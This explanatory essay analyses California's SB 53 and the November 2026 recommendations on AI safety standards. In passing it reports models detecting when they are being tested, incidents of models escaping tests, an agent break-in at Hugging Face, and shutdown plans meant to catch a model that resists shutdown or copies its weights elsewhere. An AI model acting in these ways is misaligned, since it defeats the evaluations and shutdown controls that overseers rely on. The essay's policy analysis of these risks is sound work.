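Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". But this approach requires somebody to suffer the harm that demonstrates the risk. If the harm is small and the victim can recover the cost, waiting may be reasonable. General law already covers some of these losses, though few that are purely economic.

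Compensation is a poor answer to a catastrophe, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves warned that powerful AI could cause irreversible harm. ARI points out that even if a company identifies a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use, SB 53 does not require the company to mitigate it beyond what its own framework promises.

One argument for waiting is that a catastrophe in the next few years is unlikely, but that argument has weakened somewhat since 2025. That year, Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to concentrate on the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines, and judged the evidence on that question inconclusive. Ziosi and colleagues have since written that risks once considered hypothetical are now documented, and they expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

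The federal government may provide some protection in the meantime. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models, using unspecified criteria. Newsom, by contrast, accuses Trump of leaving regulation to the companies. Even if ARI is right, outsiders cannot tell how much risk the administration accepts or hold it to a consistent standard.

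### The cost of an early mistake

A premature standard could do harm. Developers might spend their safety budgets passing a test that no longer measures the danger, and a useful medicine might reach patients late because the standard delayed a model that could have helped find it. Ziosi and colleagues worry about entrenching ineffective policies, and Reason Foundation argues that disclosure leaves developers more room to experiment.

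Bommasani and colleagues support the worry about entrenchment by describing how early technical decisions about the internet persisted after people recognised the risks. But a law that requires only disclosure is an early decision too. Companies hire staff to write the reports, agencies hire staff to file them, and other states copy the law, as New York and Illinois largely did. After a few years, all of them have some interest in keeping the disclosure-only approach.

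The damage also depends on how a legislature writes the standard. ARI's proposed federal law would cover only developers that have used more than 10^26 operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

ARI would not let the regulator lower the level of protection once it had set one. Technical requirements could loosen as safety science improved, provided the public's margin of safety did not shrink. The rule would make it harder for companies to lobby the standards away. It could also make a bad standard hard to replace, because the regulator would have to show that the new one protected people equally well, and the methods for measuring protection are still poor.

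Because a legislature can repeal a bad standard but cannot reverse a pandemic, it has good reason to set standards early where waiting could kill thousands of people. The case for waiting is much stronger when the danger is smaller or the harm is easier to repair.

### Four designs for a substantive duty

Lawmakers who decide against waiting still have to choose who judges what is safe enough:

| Design | Who decides what is safe enough | On what evidence | When |
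|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | A judge or jury | Expert witnesses, the developer's records, competitors' practices | Usually after harm |
| Fixed capability limit | The legislature or agency that sets the limit | A score on a named test | Before release, or during training |
| Approved safety case | A regulator | The developer's argument and the tests behind it | Before release or use |
| State baseline standards | A state agency | Industry practice, government tests and outside research | Throughout development |

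A reasonable-care standard adapts to new technology without further legislation. ARI supported the version in New York's original RAISE Act because it would have given people recourse against careless companies. But a developer may not know what a court will require until years after releasing the model. Regulations can supply some of the missing detail. SB 1047 would have required a board to approve regulations before they took effect, according to LegiPlex. Without regulations, a court may compare a careless developer with equally careless competitors.

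A fixed capability limit gives a much clearer answer. A state might prohibit the general release of any model that succeeds in more than half of a set of simulated attacks on an electricity company. The developer in the earlier example, whose model broke into such networks with almost no help, would know before release that its model exceeded the limit.

The limit could also stop the electricity company from using the same model to find its own weaknesses. And the score may be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a test may understate what a model would do in ordinary use. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but ARI notes that they go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

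### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show how it controls them, and reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It may not operate the installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

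Writing a safety case is a procedural duty. Having to get a regulator's approval of it before going ahead is a substantive duty, because someone other than the developer decides whether the risk is low enough. The developer also carries the burden of proof, so it has to wait if nobody can tell whether a model is safe. In a lawsuit over reasonable care, the same uncertainty would usually help the developer.

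*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make that its model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility.

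The developer with the weak filters could not use the first argument, because its own tests showed that the model could attack an electricity company's networks. It would have to argue that its controls were strong enough, but its testers had defeated the filters in two days. A regulator would probably refuse a general release but might allow release to a few vetted security companies under close monitoring. This flexibility is the main advantage of a safety case over a fixed limit.

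Safety cases can fail badly when the people who write and check them already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that its long flying record meant it was safe. An AI regulator with few experts of its own would be vulnerable to a similar mistake, because it would have to rely on the developer's account of a model that nobody else understood as well.

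### Baseline standards

Under the remaining design, an agency sets minimum standards and someone checks that each developer meets them. ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework (compliance), as the Illinois audit will, and checking whether the framework is good enough (adequacy). ARI would eventually let accredited private verifiers do part of the compliance checking but would always leave adequacy checks to the government.

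ARI would have government examiners do all the examinations at first, because it sees no healthy market of independent verifiers yet. Once there were enough verifiers, each developer would choose one for each area of risk and the government would assign another. The regulator could then compare their findings. It would also keep doing some examinations itself so that its staff stayed competent.

Baseline standards fail if the agency writes them too loosely. If it requires only "appropriate" filters, an examiner will have no better measure than the Illinois auditor has. Developers might also treat the minimum as all they need to do. ARI tries to prevent this by letting the regulator raise the standard whenever one developer shows that a stronger safeguard is feasible. That could make developers reluctant to reveal stronger safeguards, although competitors would have to match any improvement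 a developer had already made.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations for new legislation. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards.

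The recommendations go well beyond SB 53:

| Subject | SB 53 | Recommendation | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of safety | The developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for safety, security and transparency | Substantive |
| Outside checks | The developer describes its use of outside assessors | State-licensed evaluators test models during training, development and deployment | Procedural, but used to enforce the standards |
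| Shutdown | No specific requirement | Developers demonstrate that they can shut models down, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency | Substantive |
| Incident reports | Usually within 15 days, and mostly after death or injury | Usually within 48 hours, and after any loss of control | Procedural |
| AI that builds its successors | Risk summaries may cover internal use | Quarterly reports on computing power, and a state power to cap its use | Procedural, unless the state uses the cap |
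| Whistleblowers | Employees in safety roles | Also contractors and former employees | Procedural |

It is not entirely clear whom the standards would cover. Newsom's office refers to "all AI developers", but Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a minimum for every large frontier company. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, supports the plan.

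Licensed evaluators would turn the standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would fix one of the worst weaknesses of the Illinois audit. California could revoke the licence of an evaluator that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the state would also consider assigning evaluators itself instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

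Wiblin reports that the companies would have to prove they complied. If a company could not, a court could bar it from developing any more models until it did. This burden of proof resembles that of a safety case, except that the state would set the standard in advance.

Each company would also need a tested plan for shutting down its models, and an independent evaluator would check the plan. The company would have to look for ways the shutdown could fail. For example, a model might resist it or copy its own weights elsewhere, or outsiders might gain access to the shutdown controls.

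The state could order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. Wiblin and CalMatters both say this power is for cases where the company has not acted. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

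ARI's proposed emergency power has a firmer time limit. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or about to happen. Under California's plan, as UA.News describes it, the developer would have to challenge the order. The difference could matter a great deal to a company whose only product was offline.

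The recommendation on recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, has the fewest precedents. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. If the risk became unacceptable, the state could cap that share. The cap would be closer to a speed limit than to a safety test, because officials could measure the share without knowing exactly how dangerous the next model would be.

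Under a cap on the share, a company that doubled its total computing power could double the amount of research its AI systems did without exceeding the cap. It could also relabel some research as ordinary engineering, so Wiblin wants the law to define AI research carefully.

The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or children's mental health, although the experts argue that a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have to be reported as a loss of control. But neither Newsom's summary nor CalMatters' list includes a duty to notify the victim or a right for the victim to sue.

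### What must happen before they bind anyone

The recommendations have no legal force unless a legislator turns them into a bill, both houses pass it and the governor signs it. The first step could happen from December 7, 2026, when the legislature returns. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

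Becerra may not want everything in the plan. Wiblin notes that Becerra, in welcoming the recommendations, mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority but left out the cap on recursive self-improvement. Cuéllar, responding for Anthropic, welcomed progress on independent evaluation without endorsing the whole plan.

A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Wiblin thinks that would be too late, because he believes full recursive self-improvement could begin as early as the summer of 2027. Legislators have two ways to act sooner:

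- They could pass an urgency measure, which takes effect when the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, so a few defections could force them to weaken the bill.
- Becerra could call a special session, in which a simple majority would be enough. The law would take effect about three months after the session ended.

Even then, an agency would have to write the standards, and the state would have to hire experts and license evaluators. Wiblin acknowledges that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth. Two laws that Newsom signed in 2026 may help. AB 1405 covers AI auditors, and the final version of SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. Newsom has ordered state agencies to put both into effect faster.

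Companies could challenge the new law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that it violates free speech, that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, or that the shutdown power denies them due process. The state would have useful precedents on the last two points. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers raised most of the pigs in other states. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Court let a city seize and destroy food without a prior hearing when officials considered it rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. A court might still want quicker review for a model that millions of people use, since officials could be wrong about the danger.

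### OpenAI's request

OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 three months before Newsom's announcement. According to Engadget, its global affairs team asked on August 21, 2026, for a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation, and for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, "to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls".

The monitoring duty would be procedural, because a developer could watch its agents closely and still let a dangerous test continue. The duty to strengthen security could be substantive, depending on whether the state or the developer decided how strong the protections had to be, which OpenAI's short statement did not specify.

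OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI did change its position, but by less than that title suggests. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, a bill Engadget confuses with SB 53, and it supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. Diario TI found that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom complained about fragmented regulation without naming SB 53, and therefore calls the request a change of emphasis.

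A company can have several reasons for such a request. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for restraint. Nathan Calvin of Encode teased OpenAI about its earlier behaviour but welcomed it acknowledging that a model can be dangerous before release. Hugging Face's chief executive had made a different demand on August 3, for laws requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

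### Reports or an incident

California's response could support the claim that lawmakers will act on the evidence that procedural duties produce. The state passed a disclosure law, learned that it had gaps and proposed a stronger measure within 14 months. Ziosi and colleagues had hoped for roughly this progression.

The timing makes it hard to credit the reporting system, however. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until January 1, 2027. Before that date, Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked for amendments, and Newsom ordered a review and published the results. His office justified the recommendations by citing dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests. The best known of these, the Hugging Face attack, became public through voluntary announcements rather than through SB 53.

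Confidential reports may have played some part, since the Office of Emergency Services advised on the recommendations and may have received such reports. But Newsom's release does not mention any, and a governor trying to show that California's law works would have had good reason to mention them.

SB 53 probably influenced what California proposed, even if the incident prompted the proposal. The act gave people a specific threshold to criticise, and several of the recommendations would amend duties it already contains. Legislators can shorten a deadline from 15 days to 48 hours more easily than they can create a reporting system during a crisis. This benefit of starting with procedure is smaller than its advocates claim, because it depends on an accident that becomes public and alarms people but kills no one.

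If Hugging Face had kept quiet, California might have learned much less. The proposed duty to report any loss of control would make the state less dependent on luck. It would also allow a fairer test of the argument, because officials would have evidence beyond what companies volunteered, and observers could see whether legislators acted on it before the next public accident.
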